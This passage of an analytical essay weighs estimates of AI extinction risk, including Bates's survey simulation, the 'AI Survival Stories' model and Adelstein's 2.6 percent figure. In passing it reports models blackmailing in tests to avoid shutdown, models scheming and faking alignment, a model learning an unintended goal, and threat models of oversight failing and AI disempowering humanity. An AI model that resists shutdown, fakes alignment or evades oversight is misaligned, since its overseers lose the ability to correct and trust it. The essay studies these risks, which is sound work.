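In Jones's model, however, the difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent matters a great deal. With his other baseline values, the best amount to spend is zero at a risk of 0.1 percent and stays zero until the risk reaches about 0.25 percent. This is partly because the model leaves out any unusually cheap first steps. If spending a year's GDP could remove 90 percent of the removable risk instead of half, the best amount at a risk of 0.1 percent would be about 1.4 percent of GDP a year. At the level of risk in the example, the case for spending heavily therefore depends on how much the money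 would reduce the risk.

### The prior for any given decade

An AI researcher writing as fergusq started the longest exchange under Chappell's post by rejecting the first premise. Fergusq argued that superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, so the probability for any particular decade is far below 1 percent, and only strong evidence should raise it. Fergusq did not count progress in language models as such evidence, because these models could not assess their own abilities and efficiently learn the ones they lacked.

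Chappell replied that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade that has already seen extraordinary and surprising progress, and in which a fair number of experts think it could come soon, than before any such signs appear or centuries after them.

fergusq answered that most of the ideas behind recent AI were old and that rapid early progress is a poor guide. Ada Lovelace was writing about programs for Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843, and the first general-purpose digital computer, ENIAC, came about a century later. Chappell thought the example fitted his view. Lovelace should have given rapid progress a better chance in her own time than in an arbitrary decade, even if she was 99 percent sure that it would soon hit an obstacle. He then proposed a test. Imagine listing the 100 greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence, or even just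 the 50 greatest. He found it incredible to deny that the present would be on the list.

The test leads to his number if each period on the list is equally likely to be the one that ends in superintelligence. The chance is then 1 percent for a list of 100 and 2 percent for a list of 50. But this assumes that superintelligence will arrive. fergusq did not accept that current methods were on the right path, and thought something else entirely was necessary.

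David Mathers, another commenter, pointed out that this answer requires a lot of confidence. Even if fergusq were 90 percent sure that current methods were irrelevant, a 10 percent chance of those methods producing superintelligence within a decade in the remaining cases would make the total 1 percent. Mathers also made a cruder estimate. He started with a 25 percent chance of human-level general AI within a century, spread it evenly to get 2.5 percent per decade, and divided that by five for the coming decade to get 0.5 percent. He thought 0.5 percent was still worth worrying about, though he admitted that the 25 percent might be far too high. Part of the exchange was about how far to defer to experts who are worried.

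Yarrow Bouchard objected that the next decade could not settle the dispute. If superintelligence does not arrive, someone who gave it a 2 percent chance and someone who gave it 0.002 percent can both say they were right. The objection holds for the final outcome, but the two sides also disagreed about whether current methods were leading toward superintelligence, and progress during the decade is evidence about that.

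Most of the evidence since January 2026 favours Chappell. By December, AI systems had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and were doing a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. They were not superintelligent, and these results do not show that they can learn new skills as efficiently as fergusq thought necessary. But to put the chance of superintelligence within a decade below 1 percent, a person now has to be almost certain that current methods will fall short and that nothing else will replace them in time. An estimate of 1 percent looks very cautious. Raising it to 20 percent, while keeping the 10 percent chance of extinction if superintelligence arrives, gives a 2 percent risk of extinction, which is above the one-percent floor. The dispute would then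 be mainly about the 10 percent, which Chappell's short argument does little to support.

In his reply, Vasco Grilo guessed that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years was one in ten million, and said he knew of no quantitative empirical modelling that suggested otherwise. If superintelligence has even a 1 percent chance of arriving in that time, his figure implies at most a one in 100,000 chance that it would then cause extinction within the decade. The lack of a model does not justify that much confidence. Grilo supported some investigation and precaution, but did not consider more of it urgent.

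### Whether anything can be done

fergusq's other objection would stand even if the 1 percent were right. Effective altruists usually ask how important a problem is, how neglected it is, and how tractable it is, meaning how much extra effort would help. fergusq thought AI risk failed on the last two counts. Companies, universities and some governments already worked on it, and nobody could usefully study the safety of a technology that did not exist or write rules for it. Chappell replied that he did not know enough about AI safety research to comment.

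The objection is too strong, because researchers can study some of the relevant failures in existing systems. Shulman and Thornley describe a model that developers trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the model still played competently but kept heading right, so it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. It is uncertain whether lessons from such cases will carry over to superintelligence. A low chance of success would weaken the case for spending large sums, but not the case for investigation, which is half of what Chappell asks for.

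Mathers distinguished two questions that the objection conflates. Effective altruists look for the best use of the next dollar, and he was unsure whether that was AI safety; he gave his own money to animal welfare. He was more confident that society as a whole should spend something on the risk, which is all Chappell's conclusion requires.

### The cost of quoting only a minimum

Low numbers are easier to defend. Nanda also used one because he wanted to make as few strange claims as possible, each no stronger than his argument needed, since every such claim is another point at which a listener may give up. The drawback is that people may mistake the minimum for the writer's real estimate.

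Holden Karnofsky (2016) wrote *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to accompany Open Philanthropy's plan to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. He put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". By high robustness he meant that he was highly confident a maximally thorough investigation would find a probability of 1 percent or more. This definition is useful because it makes the minimum a prediction about the result of further research. But his 1 percent, like Chappell's, is about when the technology arrives, not about extinction. He also gave two minimums and no best guess, so readers could not tell whether his own estimate was 12 percent or 50 percent.

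Rob Bensinger cited this statement in the discussion of Carlsmith's draft, when he complained about writers who publish only their low-end numbers. He accepted that a low number was enough to justify what they wanted to do, but thought that many individually sensible choices like this had skewed the public picture. He also cited the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within a century at 1 to 10 percent. Bensinger believed that most AI safety researchers would have given a figure above 10 percent. When he later surveyed people in the field, the median answers to two questions about existential risk from AI were 20 and 30 percent. The survey is weak evidence about the true risk, because people who are already worried are more likely to enter the field, but it supports his complaint that the published range was lower than what many specialists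 believed.

The gap between a writer's minimum and best guess can change decisions. In the ten-year pause example, the loss was about 8.3 percent of the world's population. Halving a 2 percent risk would save only 1 percent in expectation, far too little to justify the pause, while halving a 20 percent risk, the top of Nanda's range, would save 10 percent, which is enough. In Jones's model, raising the risk from 1 to 10 percent raises optimal spending from about 16 to about 40 percent of GDP. A minimum can show that a problem deserves attention, but it is a poor guide to how much, and anyone who plans around it will prepare too little if the writer's best guess is right.

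The lower number is not always the cautious one. Carlsmith, replying to Bensinger, said that when people are deciding what to focus on, the conservative choice is to look at the higher estimates. An engineer who is unsure how much weight a bridge will carry designs for the heavy end of the range. Nanda partly avoided this problem by also giving his own estimate of 10 to 20 percent, but he put it in brackets halfway through the post, while the 1 percent appears in the opening summary.

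## Bates's recalculation with uncertain premises

Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a single probability, and Nanda and Chappell each argued from a single low number. Alex Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, thought that giving only single numbers left out how unsure people are. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Bates replaces each single number with the full spread of survey answers, multiplies answers drawn at random, and repeats this thousands of times. The essay's headline figure is a 1.6 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, though the ordinary average of the same simulation's results is almost 10 percent.

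Bates wrote the essay for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The fund put the risk at 15 percent if artificial general intelligence (AGI) is built and said that lowering that estimate to 3 percent would greatly alter its plans. Open Philanthropy later ran a similar contest and gave the essay one of two third prizes, worth $25,000. Schukraft (2023) explains in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

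### The survey and the simulation

Forty-two people answered the survey, which Bates advertised on a blog and two forums whose readers often discuss AI risk. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. The questions follow Carlsmith's premises with a few changes. They assume that AGI has been invented, so they omit the premise about timelines, and they drop his 2070 deadline. An extra step excludes cases in which someone deliberately orders an AGI to do something catastrophic, because the Future Fund had asked about loss of control separately from misuse.

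| Step, given all the earlier ones | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI catastrophic tasks | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| The AGI meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
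| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| The six averages multiplied | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Average answer when asked for the overall risk | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The simulation uses the individual answers behind these averages. It picks one person's answer to the first question at random, then one person's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplies the six. The product is a synthetic forecast that probably matches no respondent's own view. Bates generated 5,000 of them and summarised them in several ways:

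- The arithmetic mean, which is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number, was 9.65 percent.
- The median, which has half the forecasts on each side, was just under 3 percent.
- The geometric mean was about 1.6 percent. A geometric mean multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. Bates applied it to odds, p / (1 − p), and converted the result back to a probability, which makes little difference when the probabilities are small.

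Roughly a third of the synthetic risk forecasts were below 1 percent, slightly more than half were below 3 percent, and about one in twenty were 50 percent or higher.

The forecasts bunch near zero because a high answer cannot make up for a very low one. Six answers of 60 percent multiply to 4.7 percent. If one of the six is 10 percent instead, the product falls to 0.8 percent, and changing another to 100 percent raises the product only to 1.3 percent.

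### A two-step example

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps. The true probability of each step is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.5, and the two probabilities are independent.

| True chances of the two steps | Probability of this combination | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.02 | 25% | 0.04% |
| One 0.02, the other 0.5 | 50% | 1% |
| Both 0.5 | 25% | 25% |

The arithmetic mean of the risk is:

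0.25 × 0.04% + 0.5 × 1% + 0.25 × 25% = 6.76%

The median is 1 percent. So is the geometric mean, since each step has a geometric mean of √(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.1, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. (Using odds, as Bates does, gives 1.07 percent.)

If each step instead has a chance of exactly 0.26, its average, the product is 0.26 × 0.26, which is again 6.76 percent. The mean of a product of independent quantities always equals the product of their means, so uncertainty about independent premises cannot change the mean. It does change the typical result. With uncertain chances, the risk is 1 percent or less in three cases out of four, rather than 6.76 percent in every case, and the remaining case accounts for more than nine-tenths of the mean.

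The arithmetic mean of each step is 2.6 times its geometric mean, so the ratio between the products of these means grows to 6.76 after two steps and about 309 after six.

Bates's data behave in the same way. The essay presents the fall from 18.7 to 1.6 percent as the effect of taking uncertainty into account, but 18.7 percent is a poor starting point. The averages in the survey table are geometric means of odds, and answers very close to 100 percent pull these upwards. When a commenter asked for ordinary averages, Bates found that they multiply to 9.74 percent, almost exactly the simulation's mean of 9.65 percent.

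### Two questions with different answers

The arithmetic mean is the right average for estimating how likely catastrophe is. If 400 planets faced the two-step problem, with 100 for each of the four ways of assigning chances of 0.02 and 0.5 to the steps, catastrophe would happen on about 27 of them, or 6.76 percent. About 25 of those catastrophes would be on planets where both chances are 0.5, two on planets with one of each, and almost none on the rest. Someone who does not know which kind of planet they are on should give the same figure for their own chance of catastrophe.

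To answer "what sort of world are we probably in?", we need the median or, better, the whole distribution. In the example, we are probably in a world where the risk is 1 percent or less, but there is a one-in-four chance that we are in a far more dangerous one. Both answers are correct, and a person can give both without contradiction.

Bates cares most about the second question, and explained why in the comments with the example of a house. If a particular bad electrician did the wiring, the chance of a fire is 50 percent a year, and otherwise it is 1 percent. The owner should first find out who did the wiring, because they should sell or rewire the house if it was the bad electrician and do almost nothing otherwise. Bates wants funders to look for the same kind of information about AI. In the simulation, the most useful thing to learn about loss of control was whether an AGI could scale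 up its power until it disempowered humanity. The superforecasters disagreed most with Carlsmith on nearly the same point.

An owner who has to buy insurance before finding out still needs the average. A lower bound on extinction risk also depends on the average, because it concerns how much probability to give a catastrophe based on what people know now.

### The dispute over the geometric mean

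Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans see no sign of aliens when plausible assumptions suggest there should be many. He borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander. If God tossed a coin and made either ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but an empty sky would not be surprising. The average in that example is a number of civilisations, while the puzzle is about the probability that there are none. In the AI case, the quantity being averaged is already the relevant probability. Ted Sanders, commenting on Schukraft's announcement, thought at first that this made the exercise a sleight of hand. He softened his criticism after rereading the essay and seeing that Bates was combining different people's forecasts.

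An employee of the FTX Foundation, commenting in a personal capacity, supported the objection with an example. A fair coin decides whether a second coin lands heads 99 percent or 1 percent of the time. The second coin's overall chance of heads is 50 percent, but the geometric mean of 99 and 1 percent is 9.9 percent. The same method also gives tails a 9.9 percent chance, though the two chances must add up to 100 percent. Bates replied that the essay used the geometric mean of odds, which does give 50 percent here.

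That reply works only because the example is symmetrical. The commenter then proposed a game in which the player needs heads from both a fair coin and a coin that lands heads either 2 or 98 percent of the time. The chance of winning is either 1 or 49 percent. The average is 25 percent, so a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of about 9 percent, and anyone who relied on it would turn the bet down.

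Another commenter objected using only the essay's own results. In 7.6 percent of the synthetic forecasts, the risk was above 35 percent. If the share of forecasts at each risk level is the chance of being in a world with that risk, the worlds above 35 percent alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 percent, to the probability of catastrophe, so the total cannot be 1.6 percent.

Bates conceded that there might be no principled reason to prefer either average but kept a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds, and said that the essay was really about the distribution. This is a fair defence of the essay but not of its summary, which calls 1.6 percent the "best estimate" of the risk.

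The geometric mean of odds is better suited to pooling several people's forecasts of the same event. Jaime Sevilla, a forecasting researcher who also commented on the announcement, said it had the best record for that purpose. He thought the essay's main fault was assuming that the forecasts at each stage were independent, and that Bates should have calculated each person's overall probability and then pooled those. Bates had already done something similar for a commenter by multiplying each respondent's six answers together, and the geometric mean of the odds came to 2.3 percent.

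But pooling the respondents' direct answers about the overall risk in the same way gives the 23.2 percent in the survey table, ten times as much. Bates had called the answers internally consistent because 18.7 percent is close to 23.2 percent. The tenfold gap suggests that at least some respondents' answers to the separate steps did not fit their overall view.

### How far the result depends on its assumptions

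Bates ran two sensitivity checks. The first used only the self-described experts. The second used the probabilities that Carlsmith and his reviewers gave, with the timelines premise set to 100 percent and the odds of the others multiplied by 1.5, an adjustment that Bates admits is justified only by reproducing the Future Fund's overall estimate. In both, only 35 to 40 percent of the synthetic forecasts were below 3 percent, compared with about half in the main analysis. Bates reads this as support because the distributions lean the same way. But neither check supports the essay's boldest claim, that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent.

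When Bates varied Carlsmith's original numbers by no more than 1 percent, the simulation returned almost exactly Carlsmith's total, so the method produces low forecasts only when there is real disagreement in the inputs. Merging some of the steps to leave four removed the most extreme low forecasts but hardly changed the geometric mean. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question, as a commenter suggested, raised the geometric mean from 1.6 to about 7 percent. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on a few very low answers, and one person who gives several of them can affect a large share of the synthetic forecasts.

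The simulation also draws each answer independently, which assumes that a person's view on one premise is unrelated to their view on the next. Bates calls the method "incredibly brittle" when this assumption is false. Multiplying each respondent's own answers gives an arithmetic mean of 17.3 percent instead of 9.65 percent, so the assumption affects the mean as well as the typical result.

Treating the spread of answers as a spread of possible worlds is a further, doubtful assumption. One commenter imagined two people who both put the chance of survival at 50 percent. The first thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss. The second thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 99 percent chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1 percent chance. The survey would record the same answer from both, although they disagree completely about what sorts of world are possible. The distribution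 in the essay shows how much the respondents disagree, which may be quite different from how the risk varies between possible worlds.

Bates also acknowledges that the respondents may be wrong as a group and that the model considers only one AGI, although containing the first would not guarantee containing the next. These limits are not arguments against using distributions in general. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which also reviews Carlsmith's report, recommends distributions whenever uncertainty is large and the stakes are high.

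### Whether this weakens a one-percent floor

Anyone whose uncertainty matched the essay's simulation should put the probability of catastrophe at 9.65 percent, even while believing that the true risk is probably below 3 percent. The essay therefore does not weaken the case for a lower bound on that probability. More than 60 percent of its synthetic forecasts exceed one percent, which is consistent with the claim that the risk exceeds one percent in most plausible worlds, but counts against the stronger claim that the risk exceeds one percent in nearly all of them.

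Uncertainty can even raise an estimate. Suppose someone gives each of two steps a chance of about 10 percent, give or take a factor of five, and multiplies 0.1 by 0.1 to get 1 percent. A factor of five in either direction means 0.02 or 0.5, the values in the two-step example. If both values are equally likely, each step averages 0.26 and the answer is 6.76 percent. To get below 1 percent, this person would have to think there is less than a one in six chance that a step's true value is 0.5. Justifying that would take evidence about the steps themselves, which choosing a different kind of average does not provide.

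The risk could be lower than 9.65 percent, though. That figure is the mean estimate from people interested enough in AI risk to answer a survey about it, and a more sceptical group would probably have given a lower one. It is also conditional on AGI being invented, and it measures the risk of existential catastrophe rather than extinction. Even if AGI were certain, at least 10.4 percent of such catastrophes would have to kill everyone for the extinction risk to exceed one percent.

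## Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's four ways to survive

Carlsmith and Bates multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) instead list four things that could save humanity and multiply the probabilities that each one fails. If each has a 50 percent chance of success, the probability that AI destroys humanity is 6.25 percent. They conclude that, on fairly conservative estimates, the probability is at least 5 percent.

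Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne begin with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. The first two protections would make the first premise false, and the last two would make the second false.

- Technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
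- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals do not lead them to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some systems do have destructive goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

This is a "Swiss cheese" model, a picture from accident research in which every safety measure is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when something passes through all the slices. The chain rule gives the total:

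P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given no plateau of either kind) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three have failed)

### The challenge to each protection

Some sceptics about superintelligence argue that intelligence is a bundle of abilities, and may not be a single quantity that can keep rising. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent if millions of roughly human-level systems were in charge of weapons and much of the economy. They also expect such systems to speed up the development of their successors. Other sceptics say that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that training data will run out. Those obstacles might hold for decades, but the plateau in this argument has to last for thousands of years.

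One obstacle to a ban is that AI development is a race. Each developer gains a great deal by going ahead while everyone shares the risk, so a developer that stops alone leaves the danger in place. The paper treats accidents as one of the most plausible routes to a ban, but accidents large enough to change minds are less likely than small ones, which change little. The Hindenburg disaster ended the age of airships, yet cars kill more than a million people a year and remain legal. None of the paper's precedents has held back a technology for a thousand years.

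In this paper, an AI only has to be indifferent to humanity to count as aligned. A system that cared only about abstract mathematics might leave humanity alone. But it would need scarce resources that humans also want, and humans would try to control it, so it could still have reasons for conflict. Indifference may also not last, because if a powerful AI left Earth, its developers would build another one that they could use.

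Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that oversight fails because every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. Small risks add up over thousands of years, so the measures would have to be almost perfect. AI could help to improve them, but new capabilities would sometimes get ahead of the safeguards, and one such period might be enough for oversight to fail. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) had already used these ideas to defend the stranger claim that efforts to make AI safe may increase the danger.

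### The calculations

Each percentage in the table is the chance that a protection succeeds if the ones before it have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
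| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, the risk is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216. The paper also considers someone who gives each protection a 5 to 25 percent chance of working, and reports a risk of roughly 24 to 81 percent. The lower figure should be 32 percent, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

Disagreements about the four protections compound. The pessimist's probability that each one fails is nine times the strong optimist's, so the pessimist's probability of destruction is 9⁴, or 6,561, times as high.

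### Whether five percent is a conservative figure

A 50 percent chance of success for each protection may not be optimistic enough to set a floor on the risk. If all four have the same chance, raising it from 50 to 53 percent brings the total risk below 5 percent. The total risk is 2.6 percent if each chance is 60 percent, 1 percent if each is about 68 percent, and 0.16 percent if each is 80 percent.

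Cappelen and colleagues support the 5 percent with a second calculation. If there is at most an 80 percent chance that a plateau of either kind saves humanity, there is at least a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI. Keeping the total risk under 5 percent then requires at least a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight works, which they describe as a strong attitude for an optimist to hold. It is less strong than it sounds, because this optimist is barely more confident than the moderate one. Two successive protections with a 50 percent chance each give 75 percent, and two plateaus at about 55 percent each give 80 percent.

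The same calculation is a better argument for a one-percent floor. If the chance of extremely powerful AI is 20 percent, keeping the total risk below 1 percent requires more than 95 percent confidence that alignment or oversight will work, or about 78 percent in each. Progress in AI has made a high probability of a technical plateau hard to defend. If a plateau has a 10 percent chance and a ban has 30 percent, the chance of extremely powerful AI is 63 percent. Keeping the total below 1 percent then requires more than 98 percent confidence that alignment or oversight will work, or about 87 percent in each.

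It is harder to say whether that is unreasonable. The paper calls the strong optimist's 90 percent across the board inappropriate in light of its challenges. But 70 percent across the board already gives a total of 0.8 percent. The challenges are reasons to lower an estimate, but the paper doesn't show where between 50 and 90 percent reasonable confidence ends.

### Thousands of years, and more than extinction

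The answer also depends on how long the protections have to last. For oversight to have an 87 percent chance of lasting 3,000 years, its risk of failure must average less than 0.005 percent a year. For the same chance of lasting a century, the risk can average about 0.14 percent a year, which is thirty times as high. The paper's case against oversight is therefore much weaker for this century than for the period it considers.

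The long horizon also affects the two plateaus. A ban that collapsed after 300 years would count as a failure, and so would a scientific obstacle that researchers overcame after 300 years, even though either would have protected everyone alive today.

"Destroyed" also has a broad meaning. It covers extinction, near-extinction (a drastic fall in the human population lasting thousands of years) and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes cases in which AI systems hold political power but allow people a good deal of freedom in their own lives. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter definition would give a lower probability and say that readers can substitute their own. They also think their challenges apply to shorter periods, but they do not recalculate the total probability for them.

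The moderate optimist's 6.25 percent chance of doom implies a 1 percent risk of extinction this century only if at least 16 percent of that doom is extinction before 2100. If half of the doom happened this century and a third of that was extinction, the risk would be 1.04 percent. If only a quarter happened this century, and a third of that was still extinction, the risk would be about 0.5 percent. Someone who thinks the decisive systems will arrive within a few decades can reasonably expect most of the risk to come early, but the timing doesn't determine how much of it is extinction.

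### Replies on alignment and the ban

In December 2025 the journal *Philosophy of AI* published the three philosophers' replies to four commentaries on their paper. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* (2025), which makes the most detailed attack on a single challenge, argues that a conflict of goals is not by itself a reason to expect destruction. Nation-states, for example, pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and often come into conflict, but someone who predicted that they would destroy humanity would still have to explain how.

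Svarc finds the appeal to instrumental convergence just as incomplete. Parents need some money and influence to look after their children, but it does not follow that more power is always in their interest. Like Thorstad, Svarc thinks the argument needs a much stronger thesis, in this case that for a wide range of goals, an AI system's best option is to seek power even if this destroys humanity. Svarc also questions the evidence that current training methods are inadequate. The paper criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers, and cites a list of almost 100 alignment failures, half of which predate the method.

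Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never claimed alignment was extremely unlikely. States deter one another because their power is roughly comparable, but humans may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. People might also give AI systems reasons to fight by repeatedly deleting and replacing them. More recent tests have found models scheming and pretending to be aligned.

The point about deterrence is a good answer to the comparison with states. But according to the reply, instrumental convergence only has to take a few percentage points off the probability of alignment, which is too little to establish a floor of one percent. An optimist who gives each protection a 75 percent chance of working gets a total risk of 0.39 percent. Lowering the probability of alignment to 70 percent raises that risk to 0.47 percent. The optimist would have to lower it to 36 percent to reach a risk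 of 1 percent through alignment alone.

Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, doubt that accidents will produce a ban. Serious warning shots might never come, since a dangerous system could behave well until it was too powerful to stop, and companies could dismiss smaller accidents as faults they can fix. Letting accidents happen to win support for a ban would also be hard to justify morally. Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to AI, and they consider allowing or even speeding up automation to provoke it.

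Cappelen and colleagues reply that they proposed using accidents, not causing them. They know of no case in which labour unrest led to a permanent ban on automation in an industry. The Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery in the nineteenth century, failed. Unrest in one country would also do little to stop research in another, and the more an economy relies on AI, the harder AI is to remove. These doubts about the alternative are sensible, but they don't make the original route more likely. Both papers make a ban lasting thousands of years look difficult, but neither shows that a ban could not last until 2100.

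### Whether there are only four ways to survive

The total is also too high if the list of protections is incomplete. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, describes a world with many superhuman AI systems, most or all of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Similarly, no human has destroyed humanity, because nobody can do it alone and large groups of people who want to are hard to organise. The original paper treated such a standoff as an extreme case of oversight. Dung objects that, whatever the standoff is called, people who do not have it in mind when they choose a number for oversight will choose one that is too low. Adding a category for "everything else" does not solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of possibilities they have not thought of.

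Dung concludes that listing ways to survive gives an upper bound on the risk, while listing ways to be destroyed, as Carlsmith does, gives a lower bound. He recommends using both. If someone's lower bound is higher than their upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues accept the standoff as a fifth story and agree that, in principle, their model gives an upper bound on the risk, but they doubt that it overestimates the risk by much. Someone who wants to know whether a friend will come to a party can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and will usually have covered the main reasons for staying away. The comparison is not very reassuring, because that list draws on experience of many missed parties. Nobody has seen a civilisation survive extremely powerful AI, so we have no experience to show that the list of survival stories is nearly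 complete.

The concession matters because it makes the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent an upper bound, which cannot establish a minimum risk. "At least 5 percent" follows only if the missing survival stories are unlikely. A fifth story with more than a 20 percent chance of success would bring the total below 5 percent, but it would need more than an 84 percent chance to bring the total below 1 percent. On these numbers, the 1 percent threshold is much safer.

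How people divide up the possibilities matters even more if they give 50 percent to whatever they know nothing about. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) shows that adding one catch-all protection at 50 percent halves the total risk to 3.125 percent. If the catch-all contains four separate protections, each with a 50 percent chance, the total risk is 0.39 percent.

Grossi also shows how the total could rise. Suppose half the chance of successful oversight comes from using aligned AI to supervise other AI. Those methods don't work if alignment has failed, so oversight's chance of success falls to 25 percent and the total rises to 9.4 percent, 1.5 times the earlier figure. If a third of oversight's chance depends on alignment and another third on a ban, the total is 10.4 percent. The paper's 50 percent for oversight already accounts for the failure of the other protections, so the correction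 applies only to people whose estimates don't.

The model may not even give an upper bound. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) points out that AI could endanger humanity without any single system becoming extremely powerful. Banks can make a financial system fragile over many years until a shock brings it down, and widespread use of weaker AI could do the same to society. A technical plateau would not prevent this. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if weaker AI could cause extinction over hundreds of years, a halt in progress at that level would not count as a technical plateau on their definition. This keeps the model consistent but makes a plateau harder to achieve, so a reader who had pictured only an end to rapid progress should lower the probability they assign to it.

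### The burden of proof

Cappelen and colleagues say that starting from survival puts the burden of proof on people who think the risk is small. A sceptic then has to explain how humanity will survive, rather than just call a story of destruction speculative. Vredenburgh welcomes the change. Dung instead concludes that neither side can treat its view as the default and that both need strong arguments before they are confident.

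Dung is right. The probabilities of destruction and survival must add up to 100 percent, whichever is calculated first. But the choice affects how omissions are counted. Carlsmith's calculation counts any route to catastrophe he overlooks as survival, while this one counts any overlooked route to survival as destruction. The choice of numbers can also change the result. For example, assigning 50 percent to each of Carlsmith's six premises gives a 1.6 percent risk, while assigning 50 percent to each of the four protections gives 6.25 percent.

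Starting from survival also assumes that extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity unless something prevented it. Svarc notices this assumption in the paper's discussion of current training methods, which seems to treat them as a way to prevent destruction that would otherwise happen. Without support for that assumption, the method would make almost any invention look dangerous. For example, someone could list four ways to survive the arrival of quantum computers, give each a 50 percent chance, and get the same 6.25 percent chance of destruction.

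The paper's questions are still worth asking an optimist. In this model, the superforecasters' low figure for disempowerment requires great confidence in oversight or in a ban adopted just in time. That confidence needs justification as much as a prediction of disaster does, and so does the claim that 70 percent for each protection is unreasonable.

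## Adelstein's estimate of 2.6 percent and Harms's reply

Matthew Adelstein, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, makes the same kind of calculation as Cappelen and colleagues, with five protections instead of four. His *against if anyone builds it everyone dies* reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Adelstein rejects their near-certainty and puts the probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6 percent.

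| Protection | Chance it works if those above it fail | Chance it fails | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training produces aligned AI | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| A near-miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| The AI cannot kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

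### The reasons behind the five numbers

Adelstein puts the chance that people will build superintelligent agents at 90 percent, because progress has been fast, investment runs to trillions of dollars, and companies are already making systems that carry out plans. The remaining 10 percent covers a global ban, a commercial collapse, and the possibility that agents never work well and AI stays something like ChatGPT indefinitely.

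Adelstein gives ordinary training a 70 percent chance of avoiding catastrophic misalignment. Developers reward the behaviour they want, which he compares to feeding a rat for one action and shocking it for another. The models he had seen were mostly friendly, and the reasoning they wrote out before answering showed no serious thought of taking over. Anthropic had found that leading models would use blackmail in tests to prevent a shutdown, but he cites work by Google DeepMind that attributed this to confusion about what behaviour the test called for.

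Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which selected for having children but produced people who use contraception. Adelstein replies that evolution could not look ahead, whereas developers can train a system in many different situations with a particular result in mind. He also thinks that taking over the world would be the obvious plan only for a system that wanted to maximise something without limit, and most people's goals are not like that.

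If ordinary training fails, Adelstein gives better methods a 70 percent chance of succeeding. Researchers could examine a model's internal workings, build lie detectors, or stage fake opportunities for it to misbehave. He also expects several years in which AI is capable enough to help with alignment research but not yet dangerous.

The 60 percent for a shutdown comes from his doubt that AI could go from harmless to unstoppable without anything in between. He expects a weaker system to attempt something terrible first, and he thinks a sufficiently dramatic attempt would lead to a ban, much as the Chernobyl disaster turned people against nuclear power. (Elsewhere in the review he calls this chance roughly a coin flip. At 50 percent, the total would be 3.2 percent.)

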